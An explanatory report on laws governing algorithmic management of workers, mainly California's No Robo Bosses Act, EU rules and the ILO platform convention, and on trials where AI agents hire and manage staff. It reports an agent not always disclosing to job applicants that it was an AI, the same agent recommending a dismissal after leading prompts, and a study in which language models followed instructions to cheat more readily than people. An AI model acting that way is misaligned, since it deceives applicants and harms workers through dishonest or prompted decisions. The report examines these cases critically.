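In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for workers in general. Under the Parliament's recommendations, only a person could decide to hire or dismiss someone, renew her contract, change her pay or discipline her. This would forbid the depot's automatic email and go further than the Platform Work Directive, which lets software set pay.

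The Parliament can't introduce EU legislation itself, and the Commission may decline such a request if it gives reasons. That same month the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the subjects. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, a summary of its policies, accepts that these systems must be transparent and subject to human oversight. Those principles are much weaker than the Parliament's rule, because a manager can oversee a system that dismisses people without personally deciding any of the dismissals.

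The EU's AI Act already regulates how ordinary employers use AI, but it doesn't reserve decisions for people. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if employers use them to recruit, promote or dismiss workers, to monitor and evaluate them, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An employer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell workers and their representatives before using it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the system's output. An employer could do all of this and still let the system dismiss someone without breaching the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR might forbid it.

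The Act might not apply to the depot. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as the depot's scoring program appears to do. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem by covering any electronic system that takes or supports significant decisions.

The AI Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, has applied since 2 February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those that affect employers until as late as 2 December 2027, because the technical standards weren't ready.

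### The international standard

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States opposed, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lets software suspend workers. Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms her access to work. If the platform has withheld her pay, suspended or deactivated her account, or ended her contract, she can also ask for a review "as appropriate". Governments must make sure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in this process. A separate article requires governments to prohibit suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, whether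 a person or software made the decision. In a country that did only this much, a courier could lose her account on Friday evening and wait until the following week for anyone to look at her case.

In *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, De Stefano (2026) reads the text more generously. He argues that a review must involve a person who can examine the facts, consider the worker's explanation and reverse the result, because software that repeats its own calculation hasn't reviewed the decision. He also thinks that "suspension" can include shadow banning and algorithmic downgrading, which may do more lasting damage than a short formal suspension. His reading of "review" is persuasive. His reading of "suspension" is less convincing, since the treaty, unlike the EU Directive, doesn't mention restricted accounts. De Stefano had earlier drafted a stronger version of the treaty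 for the international trade union movement. A government that wants to do less can point to the words "as appropriate".

Negotiating records may not settle the matter, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed these articles in private. The duty to inform workers is also looser than the EU's. Bot Populi notes that platforms don't have to disclose the objectives of their systems, the categories of data used or the part people play in the decisions.

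The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't apply anywhere before June 2027. Ratifying countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they face "special problems of a substantial nature". Article 15 would add little in an EU country that has implemented the Directive, but it could matter much more to drivers in countries where a platform can now close an account without giving a reason or offering any review.

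## California's No Robo Bosses Act: the words that were kept and cut

The United States voted against the ILO treaty in June 2026, but on 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California, its most populous state, signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The Act forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss people, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is broader than the EU's Platform Work Directive in one respect, because it applies to ordinary workplaces. It would cover a parcel depot in Fresno, for example, whereas the Directive almost certainly doesn't apply to depots. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes it as the first such law in the country.

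McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, needed two attempts and made substantial concessions. Several changed only a word or two, but they determine which workers the Act protects and how closely anyone must review their cases.

### The veto of SB 7

McNerney's first bill, SB 7, passed the Senate by 27 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 45 to 17, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025). Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025.

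The text he received, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), already barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It also required them to give workers written notice at least 30 days before introducing any system that would affect decisions on matters such as pay, hours or tasks. Employers would have had to keep a list of all such systems and tell job applicants if software would help assess them. They could not have used customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers.

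In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the limit on customer ratings would deprive employers of a useful way to reward good staff.

His first objection has some merit, since a café that bought rostering software would have owed its baristas a notice about data sources and suppliers. But the notice wouldn't take long to write, and workers can't question a system they have never heard of. The business groups' point about ratings was reasonable, since customers sometimes see what a supervisor doesn't. Requiring somebody to read the complaints before punishing a worker seems better than excluding the complaints, and SB 7 would have required a human review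 anyway.

McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026 without the advance notices. According to an analysis by the Assembly's labour committee, on 4 June the bill still restricted customer ratings, let workers sue and limited the use of individual workers' data to set pay. By 16 June all three provisions had been removed.

The pay provision would have mattered to nurses who find shifts through apps. The state Senate's privacy committee cites a finding by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, that an app can offer two nurses different pay for work in the same hospital at the same hour. The deleted provision would have required an employer to justify such a gap by the cost of the task or by data directly related to the job. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) feared that this would prevent productivity bonuses, but the exception for job-related data seems to allow them.

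The table compares SB 7 with the 16 June version of SB 947 and the Act as signed. Legislators amended the bill three more times after the June version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026).

| Provision | SB 7, 2025 | SB 947, 16 June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered by the main rule | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
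| Human check if the employer relies "primarily" on software | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| Output that the reviewer can't corroborate | No specific rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | No general ban | Banned for employment decisions | No general ban |
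| Information on request | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data, with details of the system | Description of the data |

### Scores, calculators and door passes

Under the Act, an automated decision system is software that uses AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The software meets the definition only if its output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators, databases, spam filters and "identity and access management tools", which control who can log in or open a door.

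The depot's weekly score probably qualifies because analysing packing data is a form of data analytics, though the score might fall outside the EU's AI Act. The depot could argue that its program is only a calculator, since it combines two counts and compares the result with 60. That argument should fail because an ordinary calculator doesn't end contracts, and a court that accepted it would exempt a lot of productivity software.

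The definition fits less well with one of the main examples legislators used to justify the law. Committees in both houses retold the story of Diallo, the contractor whose company's systems locked him out over a missing record. The law could easily fail to cover another case like his. One of those systems had labelled him "inactive", which might count as a classification, but the Act exempts databases and access tools, and a contractor may not count as an employee.

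### How much reliance is "primarily"

The depot's automatic email would be illegal in Fresno, because software alone made the decision. If the depot instead relies "primarily" on the score, a person must corroborate the decision and the depot must send the packer a notice. She can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. If the score plays a smaller part, the depot has none of these duties.

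An earlier draft would have imposed these requirements whenever software assisted with a decision. McNerney agreed to the higher threshold in April, according to the Senate's privacy committee. SB 7 had also used the word "primarily", and neither bill defined it. Suppose the depot's manager sees a score of 58, remembers that the packer was late twice, and dismisses her. The depot can claim that her lateness mattered more than the score. Unless somebody challenges that claim, the packer gets no notice and no description of her data.

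When a notice is due, the packer must receive it as soon as the depot tells her of its decision. The notice must say that the depot relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also give her a human contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. This information is valuable, since Uber drivers in Europe had to go to court to learn how the company had reached its decisions. But the depot judges for itself whether it owes a notice, so a packer who gets none can't tell whether the score played a minor part or the depot ignored the law.

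The burden-of-proof rule helps with this. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected similar proof from Uber. Employers will therefore have good reason to record what their reviewers examined. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, recommends documenting every review.

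This rule appears to contain a drafting mistake. It applies once an employer has used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" was apparently left over from an earlier version. An employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone, but a court would probably reject this because the same sentence later mentions termination.

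To interpret "primarily," a California court could borrow from the EU's SCHUFA judgment and ask what managers usually do with the scores. If the depot's manager dismisses nearly everyone who scores below 60 and hardly anyone who scores above it, the depot will struggle to show that the score was a minor factor.

### From "worker" to "employee"

In June the bill protected every "worker", including independent contractors. The Act instead protects an "employee", and its main rule no longer mentions deactivation. These changes exclude most app-based drivers, because Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, lets ride-hailing and delivery companies treat them as independent contractors. Uber and Lyft were registered opponents of the bill.

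California's Act protects the depot's packers, and Europe's Platform Work Directive doesn't. But the Directive requires a human decision before a platform closes a driver's account. In Los Angeles, a driver can still lose her account without anyone having considered her case, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

A court would probably conclude that legislators meant to leave drivers out of the Act, because they removed language that expressly covered contractors and deactivation. A prosecutor might still argue that the Act's loose wording protects drivers. The main rule forbids an employer to rely solely on software for "a disciplinary or termination decision" but doesn't specify whose discipline or termination it means. The Act also defines an employer as anyone who employs a person or controls "the wages, hours, or working conditions of any person", which, taken literally, could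 describe Uber.

The Act doesn't protect even employees when software directs their work, sets their pay or schedules their shifts. If the depot stopped offering shifts to packers who scored below 60, it could call this scheduling even if the packers saw it as punishment, because the Act doesn't define a disciplinary decision. The EU's rule handles this problem better because it also covers decisions "of equivalent detriment".

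### Corroboration without an investigation

In May McNerney's office promised "independent verification", and the June version required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". In August the office promised only "verification". Under the Act, a person must corroborate the decision using the data that went into the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses.

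The word "or" makes the review much easier to pass. A reviewer who checks only the packing records won't learn that the packer spent the week training a colleague. Reviewers in experiments missed errors of this kind most often. An independent investigation would probably have required someone to ask her or her supervisor what had happened.

Corroboration normally means confirming something with separate evidence, so it is odd to let employers corroborate a score with the data that produced it. The wording allows a stricter reading, because the reviewer must corroborate "the decision", and accurate packing records don't prove that a packer deserves to lose her job. However, the section on notices refers to corroborating the system's output, which is a lower standard.

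The Act is also stronger than SB 7 because it bars an employer from using an output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A reviewer who knows about the training week can therefore stop the depot from using the score, even if her boss disagrees. But the depot chooses the reviewer, and the Act sets no minimum for her training or the time she spends on the review. The Act protects employees who exercise their rights under it or help to enforce it, but it isn't clear whether this includes a reviewer who simply disagrees with the software. The EU's Directive expressly protects people who oversee such systems from dismissal for overriding a decision.

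Workers' access to their data also became weaker. The June version would have let a dismissed worker ask for a copy of her data, the system's specific output, the name of its supplier and any completed impact assessments. The packer might have noticed from the copy that the depot had recorded her training hours as ordinary packing time. A description such as "weekly packing and damage figures from March to May" would be less likely to reveal that. Large businesses may still have to give her more information under the state's separate privacy rules.

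### Predicting what workers will do

McNerney originally wanted to stop employers from using software to predict workers' behaviour. In testimony published by CalMatters, he argued that "no one should be punished for things they haven't done". The 16 June version banned systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions if the employer meant to use the prediction in an employment decision. The signed text omits this ban and keeps only a rule that an employer may not use a system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights".

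The June version of that rule had "or" where the current version has "and". With "or", merely predicting that somebody would join a union was arguably illegal. Now it is apparently illegal only if the employer also punishes her. The Assembly's privacy committee describes a product that scores groups or locations on a "Union Vulnerability Index". The Act would probably allow an employer to use such a score to decide where to send anti-union consultants, as long as it took no action against any particular worker.

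An employer may also predict who is likely to resign and pass them over for promotion, provided it breaks no other law. A separate ban on inferring protected characteristics, such as race or disability, still applies. The unions gave the example of software that uses a worker's debts or spending to estimate the risk that they will steal from their employer. An employer that dismissed somebody primarily because of such an estimate would need a person to corroborate the decision, but that person might only confirm that the debts were real. A court might well refuse to accept this as corroboration of theft, though the Act doesn't clearly forbid it.

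CalChamber objected to the broader ban mainly because banks use predictive software to detect fraud, including fraud by their own staff. This was a fair criticism of the March draft, which also covered systems that "infer" behaviour and so might have prevented a bank from identifying a suspicious transfer that had already happened. The June version covered only predictions, so legislators could have kept it and added an exception for investigating actual transactions.

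### The dispute over cost and enforcement

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters union, cited a 2025 survey by the careers site ResumeBuilder. The survey found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and that a fifth of those managers, or 12% of all those surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. The unions also pointed to Amazon's work quotas, which California regulates under a separate law rather than the Act.

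The Assembly's labour committee cited a national survey from 2024 in which 63% of Black workers and 52% of Latino workers reported automated task management, compared with 35% of white workers. This is a good reason to worry about who is harmed by software errors. But the Act doesn't restrict task management, so it helps these workers only when the software's output leads to discipline or dismissal.

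Business groups complained mainly about cost. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association argued that large factories would have to repeat work the software had already done, such as checking attendance. If a factory's 1,000 employees each received two automatic warnings a year and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. That is a noticeable expense, but the reviews would take only 20 minutes per employee. The employer might also recover some of the expense by withdrawing warnings that would have led to disputes.

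The opponents' warning that any mistake would lead to costly lawsuits became less convincing once workers lost the right to sue. Only the state's labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the Act. CalChamber still opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill regulated "low-risk applications", though it is hard to see dismissal as low-risk for the person who loses her job.

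The penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour of review costs $60, an employer that cares only about this penalty saves money by skipping the review unless it expects officials to catch at least 12% of violations. An employer that illegally dismissed 300 workers, roughly the number dismissed at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, would owe $150,000, assuming one violation for each. A prosecutor can also seek punitive damages, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. These would worry an employer much more, but they depend on officials having the time to bring a case.

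Legislative analysts expected enforcement of an earlier version to cost the state at least millions of dollars a year. The state would have to collect 2,000 penalties of $500 to recover each million. It may reasonably decide that protecting workers is worth the money, but if it doesn't pay for enough investigators, enforcement will be weak. By contrast, AB 1883, a companion law on workplace surveillance, lets employees sue, according to the Farm Bureau.

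In Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the year's new laws "the first big stake in the ground" and added that much more remained to be done. Merchant supports the laws but acknowledges that legislators scaled some of them down to get them passed.

### A way out for unions and employers

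Unions and employers can agree that the Act won't apply to them. Their collective agreement must explicitly waive it and set out pay and working conditions. The agreement must also provide "protection from algorithmic management", a phrase the Act doesn't define.

A strong union could use the exemption to get a better deal. It might give up the statutory notice in return for an independent investigation before every dismissal, or win a limit on the pace of work, which the Act doesn't offer. But a weak one might accept a vague promise of human oversight in exchange for a pay rise. The exemption would be safer if it required the agreement to protect workers from automated dismissal at least as well as the Act does. Cities and counties can also adopt stronger rules, so a local council could restore the independent investigation for employees in its area.

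### Protecting a nurse's judgement

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, a law on AI in health care that the California Nurses Association sponsored. An April draft, summarised in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would have banned clinical decisions based solely on software. The No Robo Bosses Act takes the same approach to dismissals. A later analysis by the board shows that by July AB 1979 had changed to protect the clinician's judgement instead.

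GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) gives the final text, which requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgement when software informs their care. For example, suppose a program rates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low, but the nurse thinks he is getting worse. The hospital must take reasonable steps to ensure she can act on her own assessment. If the system prevented her from calling for help until the score rose, the hospital would probably be breaking the law.

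But AB 1979 doesn't require the nurse to examine the program's advice closely. She can follow every recommendation and still have the ability to depart from it. The No Robo Bosses Act requires a check even when the manager would accept every score without one. AB 1979 therefore does more for a conscientious professional whose employer is pressing her to obey, while the No Robo Bosses Act is at least meant to deal with a manager who doesn't bother to look. Patients and packers would benefit from both protections.

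The nurses' approach also has an advantage that would be hard to reproduce at the depot. A nurse has a licence, professional standards and a regulator outside the hospital, so she can point to duties that her employer didn't create. The shift manager has none of these. A law could give him the right to keep a packer with a low score, but he would still depend on the depot for his next promotion.

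Another part of AB 1979 comes closer than anything in the No Robo Bosses Act to banning AI authority over people. Health care providers may not use AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in clinical tasks that legally require a licence. The word "guide" means the ban covers advice as well as orders. This makes sense because an unlicensed assistant may not know enough to recognise bad advice, and would probably follow it even if free to refuse. The law still allows providers to use software to assign her rooms to clean, and it makes an exception for supervised trainees.

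AI also may not independently perform work that requires a clinical licence, and professional boards can seek court orders against violations that amount to practising without one. CalChamber (2026) dropped its opposition to the bill after the amendments, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral.

California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes AB 1979 as requiring licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers. But without protection from retaliation, a nurse may have the legal ability to disagree with the software and still be afraid to use it. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, warned that "corporations want machines to overrule us". Yet Newsom vetoed another bill that, according to Merchant, would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. This was probably AB 2575, which a California Legislature analysis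 describes as banning retaliation against health workers solely because they overrode, or relied on, clinical software. It would also have stopped companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software.

### The threat from Washington

Newsom signed these laws a day after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Trump said they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. California's approach is different because employers are legally required to follow the No Robo Bosses Act.

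Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need to persuade Congress to override the Act or a court to block it.

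The Act's broad definition could help it survive if Congress overrode only state laws on "artificial intelligence". California could argue that the Act is an employment law and that much of the software it covers isn't AI, since it lists statistical modelling and data analytics separately. A court that strikes down one application of the Act can also leave the rest in force. The depot might then still need a person to check its simple scoring formula, while a competitor with a machine-learning system could dismiss people automatically, which would give employers a reason to buy the system that is harder to explain.

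The final text may also make conflict with the federal government more likely. SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 both allowed employers to do whatever their federal contracts required. In one of the few late changes that strengthened the law, the Act limits that exemption to aircraft development and to products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. A company that cleans federal offices therefore can't use its contract to justify automatic dismissals, unless federal law overrides the Act.

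## AI agents that hire people, and proposals to keep AI out of office

The No Robo Bosses Act is written for software that gives an employer a score or a recommendation, which somebody can then check. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its own output, can do much more of a manager's job. It can advertise a post, interview applicants, write the staff rules, give instructions and later recommend dismissing someone under those rules. If an agent replaced the depot's shift manager, a reviewer would have to check months of small decisions instead of one score.

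### A shop with an agent in charge

The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies the results. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique selling books, candles and prints, run by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent's task was to set up a profitable shop, for which the company supplied internet access, a payment card and a budget of $100,000.

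The agent advertised on Indeed and interviewed applicants with the camera off, Moneywise reports. The founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring without intervening. They saw the agent pass over candidates who understood AI well, whom they had expected to fit in, because those candidates had no retail experience. A human shopkeeper could easily defend that choice. The interviews are harder to defend. The agent disclosed that it was an AI when applicants asked but didn't always mention it otherwise, and applicants who don't know that software is assessing them have no reason to ask for a human.

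| Matter | What the agent did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand and set the opening hours | Signed a three-year lease |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Employed them, with guaranteed pay |
| Stock | Chose it and placed orders | Approved significant purchases |
| First dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

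Andon Market's publicity presents the agent as its owner. The website is signed "Luna, Owner", and the shop's post *On Running a Real Business*, published in the agent's name, takes responsibility for any failure. But the founders signed the lease and Andon Labs employs the staff, so a worker owed wages would have to claim them from Andon Labs.

### The first dismissal

Before the first dismissal, the agent had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. The agent formally recorded only six of the 17 and let the rest pass, according to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder. The agent had stopped applying its own rule because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

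According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs eventually prompted the agent to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". The agent still recommended only a formal warning. It recommended dismissal after a staff member told it about the employee's earlier warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

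Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a boss. According to Amazon's lawyer, software in Baltimore was dismissing workers without input from supervisors as early as 2017, and far more often than Andon's AI.

The company's question to the agent was also a leading one. A person hinted at the answer and the agent adopted it, which reverses the usual worry that human reviewers approve whatever the software suggests. An employer that wanted to dismiss someone could deliberately keep asking until the agent recommended dismissal, then present the decision as the conclusion of an impartial system. A court would need to see the prompts to find out whether this had happened.

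Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and reported that the most advanced reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same prompts, they may partly measure how readily each model follows hints in the prompts. Accounts differ on which model ran the shop. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, both made by the AI company Anthropic.

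Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier. He worries more about later models, which he thinks companies are training to pursue goals more ruthlessly. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a co-worker called this "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". The agent had a manager's title, but its staff don't seem to have felt much obligation to comply, so it had little authority in practice.

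Its leniency wasn't necessarily fair, either. An employee who came late while the handbook was in the agent's memory might have received a warning, when a colleague who came late after it had dropped out did not. The depot's rule about three weeks below 60 is crude, but it applies to every packer every week.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up behind it. This is a good reason to distrust the "first ever" headline but a weaker one to doubt the details, which don't make the agent look very capable. The shop had not made a profit by August and was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

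### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. To find a barista, the agent posted adverts, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026).

Sweden is in the EU, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies there. If nobody at Andon Labs looked at the applicants the agent rejected, the company may have needed to rely on the contract exception. That would be hard to justify, because a person could easily read the applications for a few barista jobs.

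The agent's best-known mistakes were in ordering stock. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". By early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

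The baristas corrected the agent easily because they knew more about cooking and, presumably, weren't afraid of it. A packer whose next shifts depended on an agent might be slower to point out its mistakes. Andon Labs employs its San Francisco staff itself so that, it says, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the trials show little about how agents treat workers without that protection.

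### Agents that pay by the task

RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, has fewer protections. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents pay them in cryptocurrency for physical tasks, such as making deliveries or taking photographs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the site's makers built it in a day and a half. The founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes the business as turning humans into endpoints for software, meaning something a program can call to get a result.

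It is hard to tell how much work people do through the site. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. The site had connected about 70 agents, so if the claim was true, there were about a thousand people for every agent. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office, but it remained undone. By July, the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Sign-ups are a poor measure of employment, since JURIST's own writer registered mostly out of curiosity.

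An agent on the site can choose whom to hire and what the worker must do to be paid. It probably has little authority over someone who takes one $40 errand and can ignore the next, but it would have much more over someone who depended on the site for her rent. The agent might also stop hiring her without explaining why, and a law against automated dismissal wouldn't help because she never had a contract that lasted beyond the task.

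JURIST points out that no legal system recognises the hiring agent as a person. The obvious person to sue is whoever started the agent and funded its wallet, but a worker may not know who that is. The EU's Platform Work Directive might not help much, because a marketplace could argue that its customers' agents make the decisions. A useful rule would require the marketplace to identify a legally responsible person behind every agent before the agent can post a job. The agent would still choose the worker, but an unpaid worker would have an identified person to sue.

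### Whether people obey a machine

Research on obedience usually starts from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum. Later researchers replaced the experimenter with a robot.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues used a tedious task instead of shocks. Participants had to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. They knew they could leave at any time, but whenever they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. With a human experimenter, 12 of 14 people stayed to the end. With a small humanoid robot, which a researcher secretly controlled, 6 of 13 did. The groups were so small that a few people's decisions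 could have changed the result a great deal.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, found no such gap in a milder version of Milgram's procedure. They gave 20 people a human experimenter and 20 a robot, and 18 in each group pressed all ten buttons on the supposed shock generator. With obedience that high in both groups, the test could hardly detect a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that a robot in a university laboratory has some of the authority a scientist has there. Participants may have been obeying the institution that put the robot there, much as the depot's packers would be obeying the depot.

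Office instructions seem to work differently. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in the last experiment, which involved real money. In the first experiment, this was partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. The effect also depended on the participants, including their age and how readily they usually complied without objecting.

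This is mildly encouraging, but participants in these studies weren't risking their jobs, so the experiments mostly measure authority in Raz's sense rather than obedience under threat. A warehouse worker may attribute no mind to her scanner and still obey it because it records how long she doesn't. Resistance to unethical orders also doesn't show how people respond to ordinary ones, such as restocking the candles.

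*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 study by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, compared how people and language models carried out other people's instructions. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied far more often than the human agents. Newer models may behave differently. If they don't, an owner who wants managers to falsify timesheets might get less resistance from an AI agent than from a human supervisor, though staff under the AI agent might be more willing to object.

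### Bills that would bar AI from the post

Some American legislators want to keep AI systems out of management. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett, would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them legal personhood and forbid anyone to marry them. Claggett says he wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, according to Fox News.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit an AI system from being appointed or serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment.

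The bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' official record, *House Bill 469*, lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry association, opposed it. The two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the bill will lapse unless there is a very late vote. Missouri legislators have proposed the same ban at least twice, in House Bill 1462 and later in House Bill 1769, which a Missouri House of Representatives summary calls the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act".

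Such a bar would often change little for company directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be a natural person. Ohio's proposal would change more for officers and managers, but it doesn't define "manager", which can mean someone with formal power to run a limited liability company or someone who only draws up rosters in a shop. The words "or similar role within any corporation" could support either reading.

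Suppose Andon Market were in Columbus, Ohio. A prosecutor could argue that Luna "served as" a manager, since it hired people and set their hours. Andon Labs could answer that Luna was a tool and the company managed the staff. Even if the prosecutor won, the bill would void Luna's appointment but does not specify what happens to the decisions Luna made. The dismissed employee might get nothing, especially since courts often uphold what officials did before anyone discovered a flaw in their appointment.

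Other sections of the bill would probably affect workers more. One makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes. Another requires owners to keep "proper oversight and control" of any system that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, and inadequate supervision may count as negligence. The bill's definition of AI includes "rules-based logic", so these duties could apply to the depot's simple scoring program, which the EU's AI Act might not cover. A packer could then argue that dismissing people by automatic email was negligent, whatever title the depot gave its software.

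### Albania's minister for procurement

Albania, by contrast, gave an AI system a government title. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, appointed to oversee public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute. Procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, has a long history of corruption in Albania. Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as quoted in the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

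A week later the avatar delivered a speech in parliament defending its appointment, saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This argument is weak because Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible to be a member of parliament to become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. The government had a safer legal basis in the president's decree, which made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so on paper the prime minister answers for Diella.

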